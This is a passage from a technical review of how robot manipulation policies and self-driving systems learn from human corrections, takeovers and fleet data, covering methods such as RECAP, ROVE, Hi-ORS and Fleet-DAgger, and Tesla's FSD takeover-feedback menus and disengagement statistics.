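None of the comparisons changes the credit rule alone, so how much it contributed is unknown. The closest competing method, a filter adapted from RECAP, differs from HABC in both its credit rule and how it weights steps.

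### How good are the corrections?

Sirius gives corrections extra weight, and HABC initially copies them all equally. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this treatment is justified. Eight people with teleoperation experience supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. For each task, the researchers trained a strong reference policy and used it to estimate how far each action left the arm from its goal.

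The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the arm ended up further from its goal than when the person took over. On average, actions in corrections led to routes 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. People presumably do worse in corrections because they start from an awkward position they didn't choose. The estimates depend on the reference policy, which may undervalue a working grip that it never learned.

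The study also found that people tended to intervene after progress had stalled for a while, rather than in response to a single bad action. This makes it harder to tell when a mistake began, and a fixed window of 10 or 15 steps will often be wrong. The finding also conflicts with RLIF's assumption that people compare the robot's action with their own at each moment. A model based on stalled progress predicted interventions better, but it caught only 61% of them, and fewer than one in five of its alarms were correct.

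Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about what to try. Their reinforcement learning method gives a small bonus for each step under human control, and the bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. Ordinary reinforcement learning would also credit part of the bonus to the actions before the takeover, just as RLIF spreads its penalty to them, and the robot could learn to get stuck to be rescued.

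To prevent this, the method trains one value estimate with the bonus and another without it, and always takes the value of future steps from the second. In a test where a two-armed robot had to put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack, the method succeeded in 50% of 30 trials. Without the bonus, it never succeeded, although it often picked up the bottle.

### Deciding which parts of a correction to trust

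Corrections are harder still on a humanoid robot, where the operator controls the arms, waist, head and fingers through a motion-capture system. *ROVE* (2026), a study by the robotics division of the carmaker XPeng and three universities, reports that the robot pauses at a takeover while the operator, who sees through its cameras, tries to match its posture. Even skilled operators then often hesitate or pull the hand back before they make progress. When the researchers trained a policy to copy all of this behavior, it moved hesitantly too and did worse than a policy trained on demonstrations alone.

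*ROVE* splits each recording into the robot's attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery, which starts once the operator has clearly advanced the task. It then trains a network to estimate the value of each situation. Each step subtracts 1 point, and both a failed attempt and the end of the adaptation stage subtract 500. If the operator needs 100 steps to finish the task after adapting, the value is about −600 just before the adaptation ends and −100 just after. The adaptation therefore gets almost as low a value as a failure, even though the attempt ended in success.

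The method uses an optimistic average because a plain average over good and clumsy recoveries would set a low standard. Suppose that from similar situations, half of the recordings take another 100 steps and half take 300. With each step counted as −1, the plain average is −200. The optimistic average weights errors by 0.7 when the outcome was better than the estimate and by 0.3 when it was worse, which gives −160.

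The method then compares each short series of movements with this standard. It labels the best 30% as good and the rest as bad, so parts of a correction can end up in either group. The policy trains on both groups with their labels attached. In use, the system steers the policy towards the kind of movement labelled good.

Over three rounds, the robot's successes rose from 9 to 16 out of 20 at wiping marks off a whiteboard, and from 17 to 26 out of 30 at putting bread in a toaster. Both gains are probably real, but with so few trials, their true size could be much smaller or larger. The evidence for the three-stage split is weaker. Placing the 500-point penalty at the start of the takeover lowered successes from 13 to 10 out of 20, which could easily be chance, and this test used a version of the method that looked further ahead than the final one.

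### Removing the jolt at the takeover

Sometimes a correction fails because of the equipment used to control the robot. In *Hand-in-the-Loop*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two robot hands, each with 21 movable joints, that follow gloves worn by an operator. In the usual setup, the robot hand copies the posture of the operator's hand as soon as the operator takes over. If the robot is gripping a drill and the operator's hand is relaxed, the robot drops the drill.

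Their solution is to copy how the operator's fingers move after the takeover, not where they are. In simplified form, the position the robot hand aims for is

$$q_{\text{robot}}(t) = q_{\text{robot}}(t_0) + \big[h(t) - h(t_0)\big]$$

where $t_0$ is the moment of the takeover and $h$ is the posture of the operator's hand. If a robot finger is bent by 50 degrees and the operator's by 5, bending the operator's finger to 15 degrees moves the robot's to 60. The usual setup would have moved it straight to 5.

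On one task, the method cut the sudden change in the hand's commands by 99.8%. When operators picked up small parts, failed grasps fell from eight to one over ten trials. The method was slightly worse at pressing a drill's trigger, succeeding eight times out of ten, while the usual setup succeeded all ten times.

Li and colleagues then used the method to collect training data. On three long tasks, adding an hour of corrections to 20 hours of demonstrations gave scores averaging 19% higher than adding an hour of new demonstrations. The scores count completed parts of a task rather than completed tasks, and each policy had only ten attempts per task. The comparison doesn't include corrections collected with the jolt, so it can't show how much the smoother takeover helped. Li and colleagues say human corrections still contain "panic-induced noise", which their simple imitation training doesn't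 filter out.

In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that the jolt can also contaminate the training data. The first movements after a takeover may show the operator realigning the hand, and a policy would then learn this as part of the recovery. Their system moves the robot back to a position from the previous five seconds and shows the operator both hand postures so they can match them. It then blends from the robot's last command to the operator's over two seconds.

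Moving the robot back lets the operator start the correction before the mistake. Ren and colleagues do something similar for cars by shifting a recorded correction to an earlier time, but here the operator carries out the correction from the earlier position. A car can't go back in traffic, and a robot can't always go back either. When a robot hand had to rotate a marker between its fingers, moving the fingers back didn't return the marker to its earlier position. Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of corrections for that task.

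All five of their marker tasks succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, three of them using only demonstrations and corrections. A perfect score over 20 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

### Discarding failed attempts

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation*, argue that estimates of each step's value become unreliable when a policy outputs a long series of movements at once, and that this makes training unstable. In their method, Hi-ORS, a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The system discards the failures, and the policy imitates the successful attempts, including any corrections in them.

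The methods therefore treat a rescued attempt very differently. The table covers the case where the robot makes a mistake, a person corrects it and the task succeeds.

| Method | Robot's steps just before the takeover | Correction | Robot's steps after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sirius | Ignored | Copied with extra weight | Copied with less weight |
| Action Preference Optimization | Made less likely | Made more likely | Made more likely |
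| HABC | No outcome label | Copied | Credited with the success, weighted by progress |
| ROVE | Judged by estimated value | Judged by estimated value, with a penalty at the end of the adaptation | None, because the operator finishes the task |
| Hi-ORS | Copied | Copied | Copied |

Hi-ORS has the credit problem that HABC tries to avoid. The Hi-ORS filter removes only corrections that end in failure, though Lu and colleagues say it keeps poor corrections out of the training data. A clumsy correction that eventually works stays in, along with the mistake that made it necessary.

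Copying both the mistake and the recovery may help, because the policy learns what to do after a failed grasp. When Lu and colleagues allowed more tries per test, Hi-ORS succeeded more often, while a policy trained only on demonstrations hardly improved.

The hardest of the three tasks was to pick up a thin moisturiser container and insert it into a base. After an hour and a half of training on the robot, Hi-ORS succeeded 80% of the time. Without human corrections it stayed at 0%, because the robot almost never produced a success to learn from. When a trained classifier judged the outcomes instead of a person, the success rate was 60%. Lu and colleagues suspect that the classifier counted some failed recoveries as successes. Each figure comes from ten trials, which is enough to show that the corrections helped, but not that a human judge worked better than the classifier.

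Lu and colleagues found that Hi-ORS performed better than two methods that estimate values, but they didn't compare it with HABC or ROVE, which came later. Discarding failures is simplest when attempts are short and the result is obvious. It would do little for a car, because nearly every trip reaches its destination, even if the car merged badly on the way.

### Success with and without help

A success rate can describe the robot alone or the robot and its operator together. If a robot completes 60% of its attempts alone and the operator rescues 90% of the others, together they complete 96%. In Sirius, the human-robot team completed every task, so Liu and colleagues tested the policy separately to see whether it had improved. The rates for HABC, ROVE and Hi-ORS describe the trained policies and presumably exclude operator help, since they would otherwise be a poor measure of the training.

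The people who gave the corrections were also unlike most future users. Sirius had one operator and Hand-in-the-Loop had two. The eight people in the *Q-OIL* study already knew how to operate robots remotely, yet many of their corrections were poor. Someone at home with a new laundry robot would probably do worse, and would need a 3D mouse, a glove or some other way to control it.

The share of time under human control also understates the operator's work. When the two-armed robot learned to put a bottle in a backpack, the operator was in control for 18.1% of the training steps with the method from Teegavarapu and colleagues, compared with 25.2% without the bonus. But the operator had to be ready to step in the rest of the time, and had to return the bottle and backpack to their starting positions by hand after each attempt. Reducing interventions therefore saves little labour until one person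 can supervise several robots.

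## Training one model from many deployed robots

A company with a large fleet wants a few people to look after many robots, so it has to decide which robot gets help first. Because the robots share one model, a wrong label from one robot can make all of them worse.

### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

Hoque, Chen and colleagues, in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied remote supervisors who help robots that all run the same policy, which then learns from what the supervisors do. They judge a rule for assigning people to robots by its average return on human effort:

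$$\text{return on human effort} = \frac{M}{N} \cdot \frac{R}{1 + H}$$

Here $M$ people supervise $N$ robots, $R$ is the total reward the robots earn, such as the number of tasks they complete, and $H$ is the total time people spend helping them. The 1 prevents division by zero if nobody helps.

If two people supervise ten robots that complete 300 tasks with 599 time steps of help, the return is $0.2 \times 300/600 = 0.10$. A better rule might send people to the robots that most need teaching, raising the return to 0.165 with 330 completed tasks and 399 steps of help. But a fleet that completed only 150 tasks with 199 steps of help would score 0.15, higher than the first fleet despite completing half as many tasks. The measure is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of completed tasks, which Hoque and colleagues also report. It also ignores the time supervisors spend waiting for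 a request, which their employer still pays for.

In Fleet-DAgger, every robot gets a priority score at each time step, and free supervisors go to the robots with the highest scores. A supervisor stays with a robot for a minimum time, so that people don't jump back and forth. The rule that worked best helps robots in this order:

1. Robots that are stuck and can't continue until a person resets them.
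2. Robots whose policy is unsure what to do. The system measures this by how much several networks, trained on different parts of the data, disagree.
3. Robots that another network expects to get stuck soon.

At the start of training, the rule leaves stuck robots idle. The policy is still weak, so a robot would soon get stuck again after a reset, and people's time is better spent teaching.

In simulation, 100 robots shared ten supervisors, which were trained programs standing in for people. The rule completed the most tasks in all three tests, and its return on human effort was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. The advantage was small when two people helped four real robot arms push blocks. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a policy trained on their choices measures as uncertain even when any of those pushes would work.

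The model behind these experiments also assumes that all supervisors are equally good, understand a robot's situation at once and switch between robots without delay. In *ROVE*, however, the operators of humanoid robots needed time just to match the robot's posture. A confidently wrong policy is another problem, because the robot may not request help until it is stuck.

Sharing supervisors works well when robots need help at different times. Suppose each robot needs a person 5% of the time, independently of the others. One person with ten robots faces two or more requests at once about 9% of the time, while ten people sharing 100 robots face more than ten only about 1% of the time. But robots that run the same policy tend to have the same weaknesses. If a bad update tripled each robot's need for help, the ten people would have too many requests about 90% of the time.

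### RECAP: telling the policy which actions were better than expected

Fleet-DAgger trains only on what people do, not on what the robots do by themselves. RECAP, a method developed by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, trains on both (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The company used it to train a vision-language-action model called $\pi^*_{0.6}$. Robots attempt a task, people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an operator corrects mistakes in some of the attempts.

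RECAP first trains a value function, a network that estimates from the camera images and the instruction how well the attempt will go from there. It learns from demonstrations, the robots' own attempts and the corrections. As in *ROVE*, each step costs 1 point and a failure costs far more, so a value of −400 means about 400 more steps if success is certain. The method then calculates an action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function expected:

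$$A = \big(r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1}\big) + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

$V(o_t)$ is the value of what the robot observes at step $t$, and each reward $r$ is −1 until the attempt ends. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value is −400. If the value rises to −320 after 50 steps, the advantage is $-50 - 320 + 400 = +30$, because the robot did 80 steps' worth of work in 50. If the value rises only to −390 in those 50 steps, the advantage is −40.

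Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold for the task get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on both kinds with their labels, as in *ROVE*, and always receives the positive label while controlling the robot. This technique, called advantage conditioning, lets the policy learn from poor attempts without learning to prefer them. Unlike KTO, it doesn't need the probability of each movement. It led to much higher throughput than two standard ways of training a policy with a value function on the same T-shirt data.

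Corrections always get the positive label. Amin and colleagues assume that experts correct well, although they say that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. Teegavarapu and colleagues found many poor corrections, so this rule probably reinforces some bad movements.

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. They compared the final policies with versions trained only up to the demonstrations for each task:

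- For espresso and a varied set of laundry, the number of successes per hour more than doubled, and the failure rate fell by about half.
- For T-shirts and shorts, the success rate was already high. Two rounds of 300 attempts on four robots, without any corrections, raised throughput by 50%.
- For boxes, each round had 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections. Throughput doubled after two rounds.

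The final success rates were above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, which the researchers tested with button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. In a separate test, the policy at first often folded a T-shirt incorrectly, with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These runs show endurance more than reliability. At 200 seconds per double espresso, a robot could attempt 234 in 13 hours, and with a 90% success rate it would still fail at about 23 of them.

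### Learning While Deploying: one policy for eight tasks

The policies tested in RECAP each specialised in one task. *Learning While Deploying* trained one policy for eight tasks on 16 two-armed robots from AgiBot. Four robots restocked and tidied grocery shelves, a freezer and an open cooler. The other twelve brewed tea, made fruit juice, mixed cocktails or packed shoes, tasks that take three to five minutes.

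Its value learning also starts from a success or failure label, but it scores individual actions directly. One network, the critic, estimates the eventual reward from a one-second series of movements, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. A second network, $V$, learns the range of scores that the critic gives to the movements recorded in each kind of situation. The critic then trains towards the target

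$$y = r + \gamma^{30}\, \text{Quantile}_{\tau}\big(V(s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is any reward during that second, $s'$ is the situation when it ends, and $\gamma = 0.9999$ is the discount for each of its 30 steps. The quantile is the lowest score that is at least as high as the scores of a share $\tau$ of the recorded movements. If half of them score 0.2 and half score 0.9, the average is 0.55, but the quantile for $\tau = 0.8$ is 0.9.

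The critic thus estimates how well the better recorded movements can do, without having to estimate the value of untried ones. When $V$ is uncertain, the method lowers $\tau$ to make the target more cautious. Replacing this design with a single number per situation lowered the final score on the long tasks from 0.91 to 0.78.

The policy learns to adjust its movements in ways that raise the critic's score, while staying close to an earlier version trained on demonstrations. The discount also favours speed, since a success four minutes away is worth about 0.49. On the long tasks, the final policy was about 24 seconds faster on average than one trained only on demonstrations.

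Training began with 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were demonstrations, and the rest were attempts by earlier policies and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. The robots then practised for four hours, which produced about 60 robot-hours of new data. A central computer sent out a new version of the policy every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, data from an attempt typically took 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new version of the policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

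| Training method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before the robots practised | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after four hours of practice | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The 0.95 combines two kinds of scores. The grocery scores are the share of complete successes, but the scores for long tasks are averages over individual steps, with half a point for a step that needed a second try or had a minor flaw. The tea task's 0.89 could mean that the robot finished making tea every time, if all the lost points came from second tries and minor flaws. If they all came from failed steps instead, and failures were independent, a six-step task would succeed only about half the time.

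The comparison with other methods isn't quite even, because the winning method also trained on over 300 hours of earlier attempts and deliberate failures. It was ahead even before the robots practised, so the rise from 0.88 to 0.95 is a better measure of what four hours of practice added.

Operators could intervene during those four hours, and the policy also learned from their corrections. *Learning While Deploying* doesn't report how many operators there were or how much of the time they were in control, so readers can't calculate how much improvement the method produced for the human effort involved, or tell how much the robots could have improved alone.

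### Learning from the fleet's own successes

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, which AgiBot published with Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence AI in October 2026, stops collecting corrections after an initial stage of training on demonstrations and corrections. Up to 96 robots then improve by copying their own successful attempts. People still mark each attempt as a success or failure and put the objects back.

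Failures determine which successes to copy most. When an attempt fails, the system takes about three seconds of the recording from just before the end. It searches the successful attempts for the ten that contain the most similar stretch, judging by the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The policy then trains more often on those stretches and the seconds around them. Each piece of a successful recording has a weight $w$, which changes after every search:

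$$w_{\text{new}} = 0.88\, w_{\text{old}} + \text{overlap}$$

The overlap is 1 if the piece lies entirely within a stretch that the search found and 0 if it lies outside. If every search finds a piece, its weight approaches 8.3. If the robots then stop failing in that way, the weight falls to 28% of that value after ten more searches.

This selection was essential. On a task of packing a phone and its accessories into a box, the policy succeeded 79.2% of the time before this stage and 86.7% with 16 robots and the search. When it copied all successes equally, its success rate fell to 64.2%, so a fleet can get worse by training on its own successes.

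With 96 robots, the success rate rose to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final policies succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials each. They outperformed six remote human operators by an average of 16.7 percentage points, so corrections from those operators might not have improved the policies much.

The 96 robots still required a lot of human work. They made 9,834 attempts in a working day of under seven hours. If a person took 30 seconds to mark each attempt and reset the table, the work would have kept about 12 people busy all day.

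AgiBot's studies also compare their methods with RECAP. HG-DAgger did better than RECAP in *SOP* and tied with it in *Learning While Deploying*. In the 96-robot study, RECAP scored 75.0% on phone packing, slightly below the policy it started from. All three studies used their own adaptations of RECAP and started from different models than Physical Intelligence did, so they don't show how well the original would have done.

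### Differences between robots, operators and sites

A policy that learns from one robot can adapt too closely to that robot's camera and table and to its operator's habits. In the first stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, corrections from a single robot made the policy worse than demonstrations alone on some of the three harder tasks, and the researchers suspect this was the reason. Adding robots helped at first, but on one task the results got worse again with the largest fleets, perhaps because people couldn't keep up with so many robots.

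*SOP* measured how much faster a larger fleet learns. On grocery tasks, one robot took 173.6 minutes to reach an 80% success rate, two took 126.5 and four took 71.7. Four robots were only 2.4 times as fast as one and used 65% more robot time in total, though *SOP* describes the scaling as near-linear. After three hours, the success rate was 80.5% with one robot and 92.5% with four.

Neither study separates the effect of more varied data from the effect of more data, because each extra robot also added hours of practice. To separate the two, researchers would have to collect the same total hours from a few robots and from many.

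Robots also contribute unequal amounts of data. In the 96-robot run, each robot made between 45 and 222 attempts. Packing the phone takes two to three minutes, but one robot's typical attempt lasted only 0.6 minutes, presumably because it kept failing early. Unless the data is balanced, the busiest workstations influence a shared model most, even if they are not typical.

The 96-robot study tested its policies on two robots that had supplied no training data. This is good evidence that the improvement carries over to other robots of the same model, despite small differences in calibration. It is weaker evidence that the improvement carries over to a different kitchen or shop, because the test robots did the same fixed tasks.

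University researchers or the robots' developers ran all of these experiments. Amin and colleagues took robots into a home and a factory, but the company's own operators collected and judged the data. The results therefore apply to fleets with trained staff who watch the robots, mark each attempt and tidy up afterwards. Customers would do much less of this, and less consistently.

### Mixing old and new data

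All of these systems have to learn from new data without forgetting what the policy could already do. They strike the balance in different ways:

| System | Data used for an update | When robots get a new version |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | All data collected for the task so far | After a round of several hundred attempts |
| *SOP* | For each task, 20–80% new data and the rest old demonstrations | Continuously during training |
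| *Learning While Deploying* | About half new data and half old | Every 50 training steps |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | Recent successful attempts by the robots | Every 500 training steps in the best setting |

RECAP starts each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent the policy from drifting over several rounds. But the model has to relearn the task from all the accumulated data in every round, so the method suits occasional updates better than continuous ones.

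*SOP* gives every task equal weight and raises the share of new data, up to a limit of 80%, when the policy's recent errors are larger on new data than on old. *Learning While Deploying* uses a half-and-half split between new and old data, so by the end of the four hours, one hour of new data counted about as much as 11 hours of old data.

Online training can improve a policy far more than additional demonstrations. In one test in *SOP*, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of online training raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. The test covered the kind of work the robots had practised, so it didn't measure whether the policy got worse at other tasks.

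### Catching a bad update before every robot runs it

Some data errors don't show up in the results of any single attempt. Suppose a robot's control program crashes and restarts while a distant server is still calculating the robot's next movement. The reply may arrive after the restart, when the robot is in a different position. The robot could then make the wrong movement, and the log would pair that movement with the wrong camera image. The shared model would learn from the mismatch without any error message appearing. *Learning from Fleet Experience* prevents this by tagging each request and its reply with the run of the program that made the request, and discarding replies to runs that have ended.

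Interruptions of this kind are routine in a large fleet. During the 96-robot run, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' total time.

In its first stage, the system also filters corrections, leaving out the first moments after each takeover and training only on stretches in which a person was in control for a full second.

However, filters can't guarantee that an update is good. When Physical Intelligence trained its box-assembly policy, throughput fell after the first round and rose only after the second. The 96-robot study tested update frequency using 16 robots. The success rate was 75.0% when a new version was sent out every 100 training steps and 86.7% when one was sent out every 500. Very frequent updates may leave too little time to gather experience with each version.

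RECAP trains in separate rounds, so engineers can test a policy between rounds and reject it. The published training loops of *SOP* and *Learning While Deploying* have no such step and send out new versions as training continues. *Learning While Deploying* states that its method doesn't explicitly account for safety. A person standing nearby can stop a robot that starts to spill tea, but one person watching dozens of machines can't provide that protection.

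Testing every version properly would slow these systems down. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the success rate from 95% to 90%, engineers would need about 430 attempts with the old version and 430 with the new one. AgiBot's 16 robots made about 200 attempts an hour in the eight-hour run, so the comparison would take them over four hours, longer than the practice session in *Learning While Deploying*. The 96 robots made 24 attempts a minute, so they could finish it in 36 minutes. Trying the new version on only ten of the 96 robots would limit the damage from a bad update, but those ten would need almost three hours to make 430 attempts.

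## Feedback collection in commercial services

In AgiBot's experiments, staff marked every attempt and put the objects back, but Tesla has to rely on its customers for feedback. Nearly half a million people subscribed to its supervised driving system, FSD, in May 2026, according to Electrek. They pay up to $99 a month for a car that does most of the driving, and few of them signed up in order to label data. Since 2023, Tesla has tried several ways of getting drivers to explain why they took over.

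### Tesla's question after a takeover

Early FSD testers could press a snapshot button to flag bad driving. Cihak's *FSD Beta v11* describes the voice notes that replaced the button for most drivers in 2023. After a disengagement, a card on the screen invited the driver to press a button on the steering wheel and talk for up to ten seconds, long enough to give a reason that no menu would list. The card soon disappeared if the driver ignored it. It appeared only after a disengagement, whereas testers could apparently also use the snapshot button to flag driving they disliked but tolerated.

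The notes were optional until late April 2026. With FSD 14.3.2, Tesla began keeping the question on the screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a note. It then changed the design twice in quick succession.

| When | What appeared after a takeover | How to avoid answering |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | A card inviting a voice note | Ignore it for a few seconds |
| Late April 2026 | A large menu with Preference, Comfort, Critical and Other | Send an empty voice note |
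| First redesign | The same menu with Navigation in place of Other | Send an empty voice note |
| About 1 May 2026 | A smaller menu with Navigation, Preference, Discomfort and Critical | Send an empty voice note or leave the menu open |

Tesla owners complained that the intervention menu appeared just when they most needed to watch the road. The first versions also blocked other on-screen controls, including the gear selector, but the smaller menu does not. Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* quotes a tester who liked being able to answer later. Answering later is safer, although drivers may remember less clearly why they took over.

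None of the four menu options covers a takeover where nothing was wrong, or one where the driver switched FSD off by accident. According to TeslaMagz, many owners choose Preference when they take over to back into a charging space, so Tesla receives what looks like a complaint about the driving even though the owner had none.

A minority of drivers who tap any option to clear the screen can make the most important category unreliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 takeovers are critical, and a fifth of drivers tap one of the four options at random while everyone else answers correctly. About 43 critical takeovers and 48 others would then get the label Critical, so more than half of the clips with that label would be mislabeled.

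Other drivers double-tapped the microphone button, which sent an empty voice note. Malik reports in *Tesla Closes Loophole That Let Drivers Skip FSD Disengagement Feedback* that Tesla later disabled this shortcut. The change may have made the data worse, because engineers can easily discard an empty note but can't tell a random tap on Critical from an honest one.

### What Tesla has said about the answers

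Tesla has said little about what it does with the answers. In 2023, it thanked drivers in an on-screen message and told them their feedback would help improve Autopilot. In its April 2026 release notes, copied in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8*, Tesla invited drivers to help improve self-driving by selecting a reason after they take over. The same line appears in the 9 September notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.27.6* (2026), so Tesla was still collecting reasons then. Version 15 reached early-access users in November, but it is unclear whether it keeps the menu.

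The September notes describe training on data from customers' cars. Tesla writes that it improved how its cars handle traffic lights through reinforcement learning on hard examples from the fleet, and how they handle objects that hang into the road by collecting rare events. But Tesla doesn't say whether the menu played a part in this training, so a tap on Critical might select a clip for training, change a reward or only add to a count.

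Electrek's reporter infers that mandatory answers give Tesla a cleaner training signal, which is plausible but isn't a statement from Tesla. He has also seen some of the problems he reported improve in later updates, but Tesla's engineers may have been working on them anyway, and many other drivers had probably reported them too.

Version 15 is a clearer example of a car learning from its driver. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that the car can slow down for a speed camera, and that if the driver overrides this twice at the same camera, the car remembers the preference. It also uses the driver's parking history to help choose a space. This kind of learning can stay in one car, so one driver's habits don't spread to other people's cars. A carmaker could extend the idea by using Preference answers to adjust the driver's own car and Critical answers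 to retrain the shared model, though Tesla hasn't announced anything like this.

### Inside Tesla's labelling office

Hundreds of Tesla workers in Utah watch video from cars running FSD. Reuters described their work in May 2026, after interviewing nine former labellers and a former self-driving engineer. The labellers marked examples of good and bad driving and reported problems to engineers. They regularly saw FSD fail at basic tasks, such as pulling over for emergency vehicles or leaving enough room for motorcyclists.

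Labellers saw only the clips Tesla assigned to them. A separate team in Palo Alto, nicknamed the "trauma team", had special permission to review near-misses with pedestrians, though some of its clips reached other teams by accident. Two people recalled clips in which drivers took over at the last second because FSD had failed to recognise pedestrians in a crosswalk. Engineers need to find takeovers like these, but copying the driver's late reaction would be most dangerous in such cases.

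Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started projects in response to news reports or social media posts. One project, on sunlight blinding the cameras, followed a video of FSD shutting down because of a reflection from a passenger's watch. Another followed reports of cars failing to stop at railway crossings.

Viral videos are a reasonable way to catch rare, severe failures, since a fleet may record few takeovers at railway crossings. As a general method, relying on them favours mistakes that look dramatic on video. A car that follows slightly too closely on every trip is unlikely to go viral, and many drivers won't take over either.

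Speeding got much less attention. Five of the labellers said FSD clips regularly showed cars speeding, but engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority. One said cars often exceeded the limit by 20 to 30 mph after Tesla introduced a more aggressive mode called "Mad Max". Another had seen a car doing 60 mph in a 25 mph zone.

Takeovers would do little to correct this, because many drivers intervene to go faster, as those in the Porsche study did. Tesla also considers some speeding appropriate. In its application for European approval, it asks for permission to exceed the detected speed limit when surrounding traffic does. Tesla examined 708 European samples in which FSD was over the limit, and reports that in 98% of the high-speed cases, the car was no faster than the median vehicle around it. That may justify keeping up with motorway traffic, but probably not driving at 60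 mph in a 25 mph zone.

Two large screens in the Utah office showed how many miles FSD drove between interventions. One former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market", without consistent improvement. Two employees said each update made some behaviour better and some worse. Forgetting during retraining would produce this pattern, but so would changes in where people drove or how willing they were to take over.

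Before public demonstrations, labellers concentrated on the roads the cars would use. For weeks before Tesla's 2024 robotaxi presentation, test cars drove the route every night, and labellers spent hundreds of hours marking its kerbs and road markings. The Utah staff doubled to about 300 in the six months before the robotaxi service opened in Austin in June 2025, and worked mainly on that launch. One former employee said Tesla had trained the car for specific manoeuvres on particular streets. Good results from such a service are weak evidence of how the model drives elsewhere.

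Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. The labellers' clips are also a poor measure of how often FSD fails, because Tesla presumably chose many of them because they showed a problem. The labellers' account of how the office worked is stronger evidence, especially on publicity and speeding, where four or five people agreed.

### When takeovers become a public score

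The figures on Tesla's screens were for its own staff, but California published disengagement reports from every company that tested self-driving cars under a state permit. The companies released little other data, so outsiders ranked them by miles per disengagement.

In early 2019, Waymo announced that its disengagement rate had fallen from one every 5,595 miles in 2017 to one every 11,017 miles in 2018. It presented this as a sign that its cars were getting better at handling varied situations. It also wrote that disengagements in new territory were "actually a good thing" because each one helps the company find and fix a problem.

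Waymo's test mileage in California more than tripled, so its total disengagements rose from about 63 to about 110 even though the rate halved. The lower rate made the company look better, and its engineers had nearly twice as many examples to learn from. But the goals of reporting a low rate and collecting examples conflict when a company chooses its next test, since a difficult junction may supply many useful takeovers but make the annual rate much worse.

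*Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (2020), an article by the law firm Fenwick, collects the industry's objections. One company's chief executive called the measure "misguided", and Waymo now said that it gave no relevant insights into the company's technology. Companies tested on roads of very different difficulty. A company might test a new, unreliable version in California while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona, where it didn't have to report. Some companies accused competitors of choosing easier roads over time to appear to be making progress.

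The companies' explanations were also often vague. Many gave "perception discrepancy" as the reason for a disengagement, a term that could cover anything from a precaution to a dangerous failure. Toyota's research institute attributed nearly all of its disengagements to a "Safety Driver proactive disengagement". The companies were free to write more precise descriptions, though Fenwick blames the vagueness on a lack of guidance from the state.

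A better score would count only the takeovers that prevented something bad. According to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Waymo replays disengagements in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done. The replay may show that the safety driver was overcautious, that the car would have done something undesirable but harmless, or that it would have hit someone. By 2019, Waymo had stopped publishing how many interventions were necessary, so outsiders couldn't compare that number with the official figure.

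California has since abandoned the old reports. Under its 2026 rules, a company must report a test driver's takeover only if a malfunction or degradation of the driving system caused it. Test drivers can therefore take over as a precaution without harming their employer's score. But someone has to judge the cause of each takeover, and a company that judges its own has an interest in finding that the system was working properly.

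California's old reports didn't cover driver-assistance systems such as FSD, so Tesla owners set up their own count on TeslaFSDTracker, a website run by Elias Martinez where drivers submit their mileage and interventions. *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that the distance between critical interventions on highways rose from 85 miles with version 12.5 to 724 with version 13.2. Musk shared the figures as an example of exponential improvement, though Tesla had never released its own.

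City driving improved much less, from 21 miles to 40. The highway comparison also included early builds of version 12.5, from before Tesla switched highway driving to a single neural network. Progress looked much steadier when observers counted only builds from after that change. Version 13.2 also ran only on newer cars.

A combined figure for all roads would be even easier to misread. At 724 miles per critical intervention on highways and 40 in cities, drivers who split their mileage equally would average about 76 miles per critical intervention. If they drove 80% of their miles on highways, the average would more than double to about 164, without any change to the software.

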